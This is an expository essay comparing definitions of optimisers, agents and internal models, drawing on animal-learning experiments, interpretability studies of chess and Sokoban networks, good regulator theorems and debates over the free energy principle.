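A capped bottle of water fails Flint's test, because the water just stays where it is and nothing brings back a molecule that gets out. A satellite also fails, because after a push it follows a new orbit. A tree passes because it regrows after losing a branch, and a ball in a valley passes because it rolls back after a push. On this definition, a bacterium in a dish with sugar at one side should pass too, at least on average, since it will drift towards the sugar again if someone moves it back. A chess program, together with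 its board and a weaker opponent, also passes, because it reaches a won position despite unexpected replies. Flint doesn't think we can always say which part of such a system does the optimising. He compares asking whether the liver is an optimiser to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent in *Discovering Agents* as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as anything could, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. They think the method of Orseau and colleagues could misclassify such a rock as an agent, because that method uses only what a system actually does.

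Their worked example is a mouse that starts on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 0.75 probability of reaching the side it chose and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70$, and going left gets it with probability 0.30. These two probabilities swap if the experimenter changes the cheese's probability of being on the right to 0.1, or if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slips to the wrong side three times in four. A mouse that learns of either change and starts going left is an agent, whereas one that always goes right is not. The mouse must have a chance to learn, for example over repeated trials, because no system could adapt to a change it knows nothing about.

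A single bacterium seems to fail this test. In the 1960s the biochemist Julius Adler found that mutants of *E. coli* that could not digest the sugar galactose still swam towards it. Their descendants might stop doing so after enough generations, so the answer depends on whether we count evolution as part of the system. Kenton and colleagues accept the same consequence for thermostats. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat carries on as before, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known. The thermostat is therefore an agent only when considered together with the process that created it.

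A chess program would adapt to a rule that made stalemate a win, provided somebody entered the rule. But entering it arguably replaces the program instead of informing it, and the definition doesn't settle whether it does.

| Definition | Bottle cap | One bacterium | Chess program that searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The quantity is higher than without the system | yes | yes | yes |
| Searches by a represented objective | no | no | yes |
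| Reaches a target despite disturbance | no | yes | yes, against weaker opponents |
| Would adapt if consequences changed | no | no | yes, once it has the new rules |

If we remove the chess program's search and keep only a trained network that returns a move at once, the definitions diverge further. The network still beats weak opponents despite their unexpected replies, so it meets Flint's definition. It won't adapt to a new rule without retraining, so it doesn't meet that of Kenton and colleagues. Whether it meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition depends on whether its weights carry out a search internally. Flint's definition is enough for working out whether a system will recover from a disturbance, but predicting what it will do under new rules requires knowing whether it adapts. An internal search would let it adapt, and so would learning by trial and error.

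### What an outside search leaves behind

Adler's mutants are selected systems that only carry out the result of an outside optimisation. Swimming towards sugar helped their ancestors survive because the sugar fed them. The mutants inherited the swimming rule and followed it even when the sugar was no use to them. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, wrote in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) that organisms are best thought of as "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximisers. People's taste for sweet food similarly persists where sugar is so plentiful that it harms them.

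In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski distinguishes two kinds of process that people call optimisation. *Selection* generates candidates, gets feedback on each one and outputs the best, so only the final choice matters. *Control* makes a single attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, uses its sensors to correct its path as it flies, because it can't try several paths and keep the best. Natural selection and the training of a neural network are selection processes, while thermostats and plants are controllers.

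Demski points out that Hubinger and colleagues count only selection as optimisation. This excludes plants, which achieve complicated goals in complicated environments with no apparent target represented inside them. It also excludes a guided missile that tracks its target with a simple model of the world but calculates its course from a formula.

Selection and control often occur together. Training a network to steer a robot uses selection to produce a controller. A chess program is a controller, because it can't take back a move in a real game, but it chooses each move by selecting among imagined continuations. This inner selection can only be as good as the program's model of the game. Demski is also unsure whether the distinction sorts objects or only ways of analysing them. We can measure a selection process by comparing its output with the other candidates, but a controller takes only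 one path, so whoever measures it has to decide which other paths to compare.

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* distinguishes two kinds of optimisation by when the optimising happens. *Direct optimisation* computes the best answer to the situation at hand. *Amortised optimisation* learns a function from many solved examples and then applies it to new situations. It is called amortised because the initial computation is spread over later uses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that searching for the way out of a maze takes one second. Solving 100,000 mazes and training a network on the solutions takes 120,000 seconds, after which the network solves each new maze in a hundredth of a second. Training the network saves time overall after about 121,000 new mazes.

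Amortised optimisation takes less computation per decision than direct optimisation, but it is less reliable in unfamiliar situations. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and a lot of computing time, whereas a network that maps positions to moves has to learn from millions of games and may play badly in positions unlike those it learned from. With unlimited computing power, a direct optimiser would find the best move, but an amortised one would find only the best generalisation from its training data. Many systems combine the two methods. AlphaGo, for example, uses networks to pick out promising moves and search to examine them. Millidge reports that people also combine them, relying on learned responses when a task is familiar or they are distracted, and planning when it is new and they have energy to spare.

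### Whether training favours inner search

An amortised system might contain a direct one, if the best function it could learn is one that searches. Hubinger and colleagues give two main reasons to expect this. One is that a varied task makes it inefficient to prepare every response in advance. Suppose that a task comes in $N$ forms, each of which requires a completely different policy. Training supplies a total of $P$ bits of optimisation, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. It takes $f(x)$ of those bits to produce a system that can do $x$ bits of search for itself, and training spreads the rest over the $N$ forms. The optimisation applied to each form is then

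$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

Suppose $P=100$ and $x$ bits of search use up $f(x)=x^2$ of it. The best value of $x$ is then $N/2$, as long as $f(x)$ does not exceed $P$. With 2 forms, the best choice is one bit of search, which raises the total only from 50 to 50.5. With 20 forms, it is ten bits, which raises the total from 5 to 10.

Their other reason is that search can be a compact way to encode a complicated policy. A list of every turn in a long maze takes up more space than a general method for finding the way out. If training favours short programs, it may arrive at the general method even with only one maze to train on.

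*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) argues against the second reason. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce errors. The essay argues that this process favours short programs only weakly, if at all. The designers fix the amount of computation in advance, for example at 50 sequential steps of 100 million multiplications each, and training adjusts the weights to make the best use of it. A search may be short to write down, but it uses some of that computation to evaluate moves that it then rejects. The network might do better if it used all of it for more refined reactions. On this view, human evolution is a misleading precedent, because evolution had to fit the instructions for a brain into a genome, whereas gradient descent sets each weight directly.

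Hubinger and colleagues anticipated part of this. They expected a penalty on running time to discourage inner search, and they noted that gradual training may never find a search algorithm if much of the algorithm has to be in place before it improves performance.

The essay makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as random mazes. Wentworth's rebuttal is more general. He regards listing actions and evaluating their consequences as only the crudest form of search. A better method divides a problem into smaller ones, solves those the same way, and uses shortcuts that help with many problems. Such a method might evaluate very few complete plans, so it could fit within a fixed amount of computation.

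*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* calls reasoning of this kind "not very search-like", so part of the dispute is about what counts as search. Gauss-Jordan elimination, for instance, solves a set of linear equations without trying out any candidate solutions. *Searching for Search* says that the meaning of "search" quickly becomes unclear when one looks for the general class behind the familiar examples. The argument that search takes too much computation makes it unlikely that a network compares thousands of moves before giving a single output, but it is much weaker against efficient methods. It is also weaker for networks that can run for many steps and store intermediate results. The clearest evidence of learned planning comes from a network of that kind.

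### Spoiling the reward

Experiments on behaviour can rule out some mechanisms before anyone looks inside a system. Psychologists use *outcome devaluation* to find out whether an animal acts because of the result it expects. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson introduced a well-controlled version in *Instrumental responding following reinforcer devaluation* (1981), which works as follows:

1. Rats learn to press a lever for one kind of food pellet. They also get another kind for free, whatever they do.
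2. With the lever out of reach, the experimenters make the rats ill after they eat one of the two kinds, until the rats refuse it. For some rats this is the kind they had worked for, and for others it is the free kind.
3. The lever comes back, but pressing it no longer delivers anything.

In the last stage, the rats averse to the pellets they had worked for pressed less than the rats averse to the free pellets. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference.

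The lever must deliver nothing in the last stage, because otherwise the rats could learn from new experience that pressing leads to something nasty. A rat that had only stored "pressing is good" would have had no reason to change that and would have kept pressing. The rats that stopped must have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings these pellets and that these pellets are bad. The experiment therefore applies the idea of Kenton and colleagues to an animal. The experimenters change the value of a consequence, let the animal find out, and check whether its policy changes.

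Adams reported in 1982 that the result depends on the amount of training. Rats that had earned 100 pellets reduced their pressing after devaluation, but rats that had earned 500 did not. Both groups had behaved much the same before the devaluation, but the extra practice seems to have replaced a response to the expected outcome with a fixed habit. The effect is harder to produce in people, and Sanne de Wit and colleagues describe five unsuccessful attempts in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018).

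A rat that passes the test may still not be searching among options. A rat following the rule "press in proportion to how good the lever's pellets are now" would also pass, though it would consider only one action. The test shows that the animal's behaviour depends on a stored outcome and its current value, which is part of what Hubinger and colleagues require of an optimiser.

### A choice in two steps

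*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), by Nathaniel Daw, Samuel Gershman and colleagues, describes a task that tests whether people use their knowledge of which action leads where. The spaceship task on which Binz and colleagues tested Centaur is a version of it. The participant first chooses A or B. A leads to place X 70% of the time and to place Y 30% of the time, while B leads to Y 70% of the time and to X 30% of the time. At X or Y the participant chooses again between two options, each of which pays out with a probability that drifts slowly during the session.

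The most informative trials are those with an unusual transition. Suppose someone chooses A, unexpectedly ends up at Y, and wins. If they repeat whatever came before a reward, they will choose A again. Planning makes a switch to B more likely, because a planner will now value Y more, and B leads to Y more often than A does. If the estimated value of Y rises by 0.2, the value of B rises by $0.7\times0.2=0.14$ and the value of A by only $0.3\times0.2=0.06$.

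The participants showed signs of both habit and planning. A reward made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as it would if they were acting from habit, but the effect was smaller after an unusual transition, as it would be if they were planning. Daw and colleagues concluded that people mix the two, and many researchers have since used the task to estimate how much a person or an animal plans.

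However, a simple strategy can mimic planning. Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan demonstrated this with simulations in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (2015). One strategy they considered uses the result of the last trial as a cue for the next choice:

| Last trial | Next choice |
|---|---|
| Won at X | A |
| Lost at X | B |
| Won at Y | B |
| Lost at Y | A |

Someone who follows this table will switch from A to B after an unexpected win at Y, just as a planner would. But the table doesn't include the 70% and 30% probabilities, and following it requires no comparison of A with B. Ordinary habit learning could produce each row, because choosing B after a win at Y tends to bring a reward. This would take a lot of practice, so it is a more serious concern for animals that do the task for weeks than for people who do it for an hour.

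Researchers can also mistake planning for habit. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare gave participants more thorough instructions, and the participants' choices looked almost entirely like planning. They also showed that people who plan with a wrong idea of how the task works can appear to be acting from habit. Some of the apparent habit in earlier studies may therefore have been planning based on a misunderstanding of the task.

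Jane Wang, Zeb Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, trained a recurrent neural network on the two-step task with a learning method that does no planning. When they froze its weights and tested it, its choices had the same pattern as a planner's. Training may have produced an inner planner or something closer to the four-row table, and we can't tell which from the choices alone.

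### Reading a computation off a physical system

The next step is to look inside the system. To tell what it computes, an observer needs a *decoding*, a rule that assigns symbols or numbers to physical states. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, point out that engineers choose the decoding before they build a computer, but nobody chose one for a brain or a cell.

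Which function an electronic gate computes depends on this choice. Suppose a gate's output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. The gate computes "and" if a high voltage stands for 1, but "or" if it stands for 0.

Wolpert and Korbel sketch a proof of a much stronger result for systems that can run any program. Each starting state of such a system encodes a program and its input. An observer can choose any program, keep only the starting states that encode it, and relabel each state with the input alone. Under this decoding, the system computes whatever the chosen program computes. The same physical system can therefore count as performing infinitely many computations. They consider the question of which one is "the" computation ill-posed, and their framework identifies the whole set.

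Claims about a system's inner workings need not be arbitrary, because a decoding of the system's internal state also predicts what will happen if someone changes that state. If a pattern of activity stands for a planned move, replacing it with the pattern for a different move should change what the system does. Researchers who study trained networks often find a decoding by fitting a *probe*, a small model that predicts something of interest from the network's internal activity. An accurate probe isn't enough on its own, since the network may never use the information, or the probe may have computed the answer itself. In stronger experiments, researchers therefore also alter the activity and observe the effect.

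### Look-ahead in a chess network

Erik Jenner, Shreyas Kapur and colleagues did both in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They studied the network inside the chess engine Leela, without the search the engine normally runs with it. The network holds a separate list of numbers for each square of the board and updates all the lists from layer to layer, so the researchers could test whether a square that matters only later in the game affects the choice of the next move.

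They used chess puzzles whose solution is a move, the opponent's reply and a second move. For each puzzle they also made a slightly different position in which the solution no longer worked. They ran the network on both positions and copied the numbers for a single square from the altered run into the original one. In the middle layers, copying the numbers for the square where the second move would land had an unusually large effect, making the network much less likely to choose the correct first move.

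They also found parts of the network that carry information from the squares of later moves to the squares of earlier ones. In one of those parts, blocking this route did more damage than blocking all the part's other connections. They then fitted a simple probe that predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy in positions where the network identified a single best line.

These results are good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. They are weaker evidence of search, because a network could represent one continuation without comparing it with others. Jenner and colleagues also selected positions in which look-ahead was likely to matter, so the results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play.

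Later studies give mixed evidence. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), Diogo Cruz reports that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and finds evidence that it considers more than one line of play, though this behaviour varies greatly between positions. In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025), Elias Sandmann, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek worked out which move the network would rank highest if it stopped at each layer. In some puzzles, the correct move ranked highest at an early layer, but later layers discarded it. A search that keeps the best move found so far shouldn't discard the correct move if its evaluations are sound, so the result fits a collection of competing rules of thumb at least as well as it fits search.

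### Planning in Sokoban

The evidence is stronger for a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network on Sokoban without building in any planning. It solved more levels when they let it run for extra steps before its first move. A fixed table of reactions would gain nothing from the delay. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues found that their version of the network sometimes moved in circles on hard levels, which gave it extra computing steps before it had to commit itself.

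In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush, Stephen Chung and colleagues looked for the plans inside the network. They fitted probes that predicted, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which they would next push a box off it. Together these predictions form a map of the intended route. The map became more accurate as the network ran for more steps. To test whether the network used the map, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, then changed the network's internal state on a few squares to match the probe's pattern for the long route. This could steer the network onto the long route. The plans also emerged at about the same point in training as the ability to benefit from extra time.

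In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque and colleagues then traced part of the procedure in the network's weights. Certain groups of units each represent pushing a box in one direction. The weights between them extend a route forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so a different route can form.

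This network generates partial plans and discards some of them before it acts, which comes closer to Hubinger and colleagues' definition than anything found so far in the chess network. It's less clear whether the network represents an objective. Its routes can start from the targets, but no one has identified a score that it assigns to a finished plan, and Taufeeque and colleagues call their account partial. The procedure also seems specific to Sokoban, so it wouldn't meet Wentworth's definition of search, which covers only methods that solve a broad class of problems. If pushing boxes onto one kind of target stopped earning reward, the network would probably keep doing it until someone retrained it, much as Adams's 500-pellet rats kept pressing for food they no longer wanted.

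## Whose model is it, the observer's or the organism's?

The evidence that the Sokoban network holds a plan was strong because changing its internal map could change the player's route. Many claims that an animal or a machine "has a model" of its surroundings have much weaker evidence. Some rely on a theorem that applies to anything that keeps conditions steady, seemingly including thermostats.

People use the word "model" to make three different claims. A biologist who writes equations for how *E. coli* tumbles has a model of the bacterium. The bacterium itself *has a model* of its surroundings if its internal states stand for something outside it, such as whether sugar is increasing, and change appropriately as inputs arrive. And a thing *is a model* of its surroundings if its states parallel theirs. A tide clock is a model of the tide because its hand goes round in step with high and low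 water, although the clock receives no information about the sea. Scientists can model anything they choose to describe, so a scientist's model of an organism isn't evidence that the organism has or is a model of its surroundings.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a paper whose title claims that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In their set-up, a system is in one of several states, a regulator responds with an action, and the state and action together determine an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Formally, it minimises the outcome's entropy, a measure of how widely the outcomes spread. (By this measure, a regulator that always kept a room at 5 degrees would be perfect.)

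Suppose the weather is either cold or mild and a heater has a high and a low setting. In cold weather the room reaches 20 degrees on high and 14 on low. In mild weather it reaches 26 on high and 20 on low. A regulator that sometimes chose high and sometimes low in cold weather would produce both 20 and 14 degrees, and it could lower the entropy by always producing whichever of the two was already more common overall. The best regulator therefore produces a single temperature in each kind of weather, here by choosing high when it is cold and low when it is mild, so its setting is a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby count such a regulator as a model because its behaviour is a coarse copy of the system's.

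A second high setting might warm the room just as much but make more noise. A regulator that tossed a coin between the two high settings in cold weather would still keep the room at 20 degrees, but the weather would no longer determine its setting. Conant and Ashby excluded such regulators as "unnecessarily complex". Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the proof therefore covers only some good regulators. The proof also uses "model" in a weak sense, since a regulator that did the same thing in every state would count as a model if that happened to be best.

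Researchers in artificial life have built many agents that do their tasks with no apparent internal model. Virgo and colleagues wanted a theorem that holds for every good regulator, including these, so they asked when an agent *has* a model.

### A thermostat with beliefs

They treat the agent and its environment as two machines. The agent has a set of internal states $X$, a rule $r$ that gives an action for each state, and a rule $u$ that gives the next state from the current one and a sensor reading. The environment has its own states $Y$ and a rule $e$ that turns its state and the agent's action into a new state and a reading. One step takes the pair from $(x,y)$ to

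$$h(x,y)=\big(u(x,s),\,y'\big),\quad\text{where } (y',s)=e\big(y,r(x)\big)$$

For example, a hypothetical thermostat has two internal states, on and off. Each minute the room gets one degree warmer if the heater is on and one degree cooler if it is off. The sensor then reads "cold" if the new temperature is below 20 degrees and "warm" otherwise, and the thermostat turns on after "cold" and off after "warm".

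An observer now chooses a *good set*, which contains the combinations of agent and environment that count as success. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a room between 19 and 25 degrees. In whole degrees, there are 14 combinations of temperature and thermostat state. Two of them fail within a minute, because the room falls to 18 degrees if the heater is off at 19 and rises to 26 if the heater is on at 25. The other 12 lead only to one another. They form a *regulating set*, a non-empty part of the good set that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The agent is a good regulator if such a set exists.

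The observer reads the agent's beliefs off the regulating set. The belief that goes with an internal state $x$ is the set of environment states that occur together with it:

$$\psi(x)=\{\,y : (x,y)\in R\,\}$$

Here $R$ is the regulating set. In the example, "on" stands for the belief that the room is between 19 and 24 degrees, and "off" for the belief that it is between 20 and 25.

These beliefs have to change as a careful reasoner's would. The reasoner takes every temperature that seems possible, works out what the action does to it, and throws out the results that don't fit the new reading. Whatever remains must lie within the belief that goes with the agent's next state:

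$$\{\,y' : (y',s)=e(y,r(x))\text{ for some }y\in\psi(x)\,\}\subseteq\psi\big(u(x,s)\big)$$

Suppose the thermostat is off, and "off" stands for the belief that the room is between 20 and 25 degrees. After a minute of cooling, the room must be between 19 and 24. A reading of "warm" narrows this to 20 to 24, which lies within the belief for "off". A reading of "cold" leaves only 19. The thermostat then turns on, which loses some information because "on" stands for anything from 19 to 24. The condition permits this because a reasoner may forget details that the task doesn't need.

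The proof is little more than rewriting. If the pair never leaves the regulating set, every temperature in the current belief leads to one in the next belief, which is the consistency condition. If the regulating set lies inside the good set, every temperature the agent considers possible satisfies its goal. So an agent is a good regulator of an environment exactly when an observer can attribute to it consistent beliefs about that environment under which its goal is always met.

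The good set may also concern the agent's own states, such as an animal's body temperature. The beliefs are still about the environment, so an organism that regulates only itself also gets a model of its surroundings.

### How little such a model can contain

Our thermostat also has a much smaller regulating set. Once it has settled, it alternates between off at 20 degrees and on at 19, and these two combinations satisfy the definition on their own. If the observer uses this set, "on" stands for certainty that the room is at exactly 19 degrees. The observer can therefore consistently interpret the same thermostat as either uncertain or certain about the temperature, depending on which set they use.

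Virgo and colleagues extend the point with the example of a doorstop, which has one internal state and keeps the door open just by existing. The theorem assigns it a belief that may be very complicated, since it can describe everything about the surroundings that goes with an open door. But the belief never changes, because the doorstop has only one internal state. They call this interpretation trivial and use it to account for the apparent counterexamples from artificial life. At the other extreme is a detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects, and whose internal states change with each clue. Many agents lie somewhere between the two, and Virgo and colleagues leave open how to measure where.

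The environment in the interpretation needn't be the system's real one either. Dennett pointed out that a thermostat's mechanism could regulate the water in a tank, so by the theorem an observer can interpret the thermostat as having beliefs about a tank, even while it hangs on a living-room wall.

Virgo and colleagues therefore treat the model as part of a stance that an observer takes, much like Dennett's intentional stance. The observer decides where the agent ends, what it is trying to do, and which regulating set explains how it does it. The system's dynamics limit these choices. If we had taken our thermostat's goal to be keeping the room between 10 and 12 degrees, it would have had no regulating set, because it keeps heating until the room reaches 20. Several interpretations do work, though, and nothing in the thermostat singles one out. The theorem gives us good reason to stop saying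 that regulation is possible without any model, but little reason to expect a model that an engineer could find by opening the machine. It also covers only deterministic machines that run in discrete time steps, and Virgo and colleagues see no obvious way to extend it to random ones.

### Adding optimal actions

An interpretation can also include a reward for the agent to pursue. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, replace sets of possible states with probabilities and require the machine to act for the best. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which rewards depend on a hidden state and the decision-maker sees only sensor readings. Their interpretation gives each machine state $m$ a probability distribution $\psi(m)$ over the hidden states. After each input, the distribution for the new machine state must be the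 one that Bayes' rule gives. The machine's output $\omega(m)$ must also be the best action for its current beliefs:

$$\omega(m)=\pi^*\big(\psi(m)\big)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy for the decision problem.

Their example uses a problem with two hidden states that Edward Sondik published in 1978. The machine's entire state is a number between 0 and 1, which the observer reads as the probability of the first hidden state. If the number is 0 and the first of two possible inputs arrives, a fixed formula changes it to 0.25. To check this against Bayes' rule, we start with certainty about the second hidden state. The action that the machine takes there leads to either hidden state with probability 0.5, and the first input then has a probability of 0.2 in the first state and 0.6 in the second. The new probability is

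$$\frac{0.5\times0.2}{0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.6}=0.25$$

Orseau and colleagues compared how well two descriptions predict behaviour. Biehl and Virgo instead assume that we know the machine's internal dynamics and ask whether those dynamics are consistent with beliefs and a goal. They don't require the beliefs to be correct. Suppose we put our thermostat, switched off, in a room at 25 degrees, and interpret "off" as certainty that the room is at 20. If that belief were true, the next input would be "cold", but it is "warm". Biehl and Virgo's conditions don't restrict what a machine does after an input that its beliefs rule out, so the interpretation still meets them even though the belief was false.

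Requiring a system to take the best action excludes no behaviour unless the observer restricts the rewards, because every action is equally good when the reward is zero everywhere. Requiring exact Bayesian updating does exclude many systems, including any animal that only approximates it.

### Recovering the model from the choices

In all these interpretations the observer brings a model of the environment and checks whether it fits the agent. Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that an observer can instead recover the model from the agent's choices, if the agent can reach many different goals.

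They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent sees the current state completely, that the probabilities of moving between states never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent accepts goals made up of several steps. For every goal of up to $n$ steps, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Let $P$ be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to some other state. An observer who can set the agent goals and watch its choices can then calculate an estimate $\hat P$ that satisfies

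$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The mouse on the icy floor, which reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75, shows where this comes from. In a thought experiment, we ask it to go right 100 times, returning to the middle after each attempt, and to achieve one of two results, either at most $k$ attempts ending on the right or more than $k$. The mouse announces its choice with its first move. For small $k$ it should choose "more than $k$", and for large $k$ "at most $k$". If it always makes the better choice, it switches when $k$ is within 1 of 75, so we can infer the probability to within 0.01 from its choices, without seeing the ice.

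A less reliable mouse may switch too early or too late, but not by much, because choosing the clearly worse result would lower its success rate too far. If each attempt takes two steps and the announcement takes one, then $n=201$. With $\delta=0.2$, the error is at most about 0.048, so the estimate lies between roughly 0.70 and 0.80. Longer goals and fewer failures make the estimate more accurate. Single-step goals don't work, because the mouse's choice then shows only which action is more likely to succeed, not how likely it is to succeed.

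This partly answers the observer-relative reading. The theorem doesn't apply to a doorstop, which pursues at most one goal. For agents that do qualify, the recovered probabilities aren't trivial, and they aren't the observer's invention, since two observers who ask the same questions will get the same numbers. But an observer still has to decide what counts as a state and an action, and how to give the agent a goal. The theorem's assumptions are also demanding. Few animals would take on the goal of slipping on ice at least 26 times out of 100, and no animal sees the complete state of its surroundings.

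The theorem also does not specify how the agent stores the information. An enormous table with a separate response for every goal would meet the theorem's conditions, and the observer could calculate the probabilities from it even though the agent never did. So the theorem shows that the choices of a sufficiently versatile agent contain a model of its environment. Experiments like those on the Sokoban network are needed to test whether the agent uses that model to choose.

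### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free energy principle* is more ambitious than any of these theorems, and its supporters apply it to cells, brains and societies. It starts by dividing the world into a thing's internal states $\mu$, the external states $\eta$, and the states $b$ of a boundary between them, called a *Markov blanket*. Internal and external states affect each other only through the blanket, as a cell's interior and its surroundings do through the cell's membrane.

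A thing that persists is usually in states that are typical of it. A fish is usually in water, and a fish on land won't remain a fish for long. The *surprisal* of a state is the negative logarithm of its probability, so typical states have low surprisal. In plain words, the principle is that anything with a blanket that lasts will look as if it keeps its surprisal low by estimating what is going on outside. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2025), in *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics*, state the central inequality as

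$$F(\mu,b)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\eta)\,\|\,p(\eta\mid b)\big)-\ln p(\mu,b)\;\ge\;-\ln p(\mu,b)$$

The last term is the surprisal. The distribution $q$ describes the outside world and depends on the internal states, which the modeller reads as encoding it. The correct distribution, given the state of the blanket, is $p(\eta\mid b)$. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the mismatch between the two and is never negative, so the *free energy* $F$ is never less than the surprisal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cell is in a state with probability 0.1, so its surprisal is 2.30. Given what is touching its membrane, the chance of sugar nearby is 80%, but its internal state encodes a chance of 50%. The mismatch is 0.22 and the free energy is 2.53. If the internal state encoded 80%, the free energy would fall to 2.30, equal to the surprisal.

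Statisticians lower free energy because this is a practical way to approximate Bayes' rule. The free energy principle connects this technique to physics. A system that keeps returning to typical states moves, on average, towards lower surprisal. When the mismatch is zero, free energy equals surprisal, so we can describe the same movement as lowering free energy and therefore as inference. Ramstead and colleagues say that they stipulate a mismatch of zero, so the description as inference follows from how they set up the mathematics and does not depend on finding a calculation inside the cell.

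That makes the principle extremely general. In *On Bayesian Mechanics*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2023) apply it even to stones, over a suitable length of time. They use "belief" to mean only a probability distribution, and they hold that the principle can't distinguish living things from lifeless ones.

### The map and the territory

Critics have accused supporters of the principle of treating parts of a scientist's model as parts of the organism. In *Living models or life modelled?*, van Es argues that the literature confuses the models scientists use to understand organisms with models organisms use to find their way around. If we take the second kind literally, van Es argues, we will find models everywhere and the word will lose its meaning. Even where an organism has a mechanism that fits the mathematics, its states only vary with its surroundings and don't represent them.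 Van Es therefore recommends *instrumentalism*, which treats the models purely as scientists' tools.

In *The math is not the territory* (2021), Andrews also warns against confusing the two but rejects this argument. Andrews separates a model's mathematical structure from what a scientist takes it to be about. In 1910 Alfred Lotka wrote a pair of equations for chemical reactions that speed themselves up. Vito Volterra later used equations of the same form to explain why predatory fish became more common in the Adriatic when fishing almost stopped during the First World War. The equations are about neither chemicals nor fish. For Andrews, the free energy principle is also a mathematical structure with no content of its own, so it is a mistake to ask whether it is true. Only the models people build with it can be right or wrong. Andrews also accuses van Es of confusing different senses of "model",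 since a *generative model* in statistics is just a joint probability distribution, and few scientific models are joint probability distributions.

A third group defends *realism*, the view that such models can aim to be true of organisms. In *The Literalist Fallacy & the Free Energy Principle*, Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson argue that even if organisms don't literally embody this mathematics, it doesn't follow that the models are only tools. Galileo's frictionless planes don't exist, but his work on motion still described real projectiles. Kirchhoff and his colleagues are right that a model can simplify something and still describe it truly. But this doesn't answer van Es's complaint about finding models everywhere, because a notion of "model" can be accurate and still apply to too many things.

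Three supporters, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, reply in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022) that the two models are mathematically distinct. The generative model belongs to the scientist and covers the whole system, inside and outside. The distribution $q$ covers only the outside and is encoded by the internal states. The scientist's map therefore describes things that appear to carry maps of their own. They add that the organism need not literally perform inference, just as a thrown stone need not calculate its path.

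The first part of this reply succeeds, because a theory with separate symbols for the scientist's model and the organism's need not confuse them, even if people who write about it do. The second part defends the principle by giving up the claim that van Es attacked. In 2022 this defence appeared alongside stronger statements, including that it is "mathematically indisputable" that systems that estimate statistics hold probabilistic beliefs. The 2025 version calls inference a "useful explanatory fiction", which the object itself may or may not entertain. It also denies that the generative model is encoded in the brain and admits that the literature has often blurred the terms.

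Ramstead and colleagues also argued in 2022 that a free-energy model is the best possible model of a physical system, given what the scientist knows. They based this on the principle of maximum entropy, which picks the distribution that assumes the least beyond the known constraints. But they accept that the scientist has to supply the right constraints, and that this is most of the work of modelling a particular system. The best model given the constraints can therefore still be wrong about the organism. Nor does the argument show that the organism uses the same method. They infer that by assuming that the organism models its environment optimally.

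### What "as if" means

Michael Kirchhoff, one of the three realists, returned to the question in his 2025 book *The Idealized Mind*. According to Friston in *The Physics of 'As If'*, Kirchhoff argues that we can speak of the brain as performing inference with a generative model only by idealising the brain. Friston compares this with the joke about a physicist who solves a dairy farmer's problem, but only for spherical cows in a vacuum.

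Friston answers that "as if" stands for a mathematical equivalence. An astronomer can treat the moon as a sphere with a position and a velocity, and Friston holds that this description is exact at that scale, although someone landing there needs to know about the craters. He says that large groups of neurons can also be described as performing inference, and that this description is exact at a suitable scale. In a note he concedes that practical models usually add approximations.

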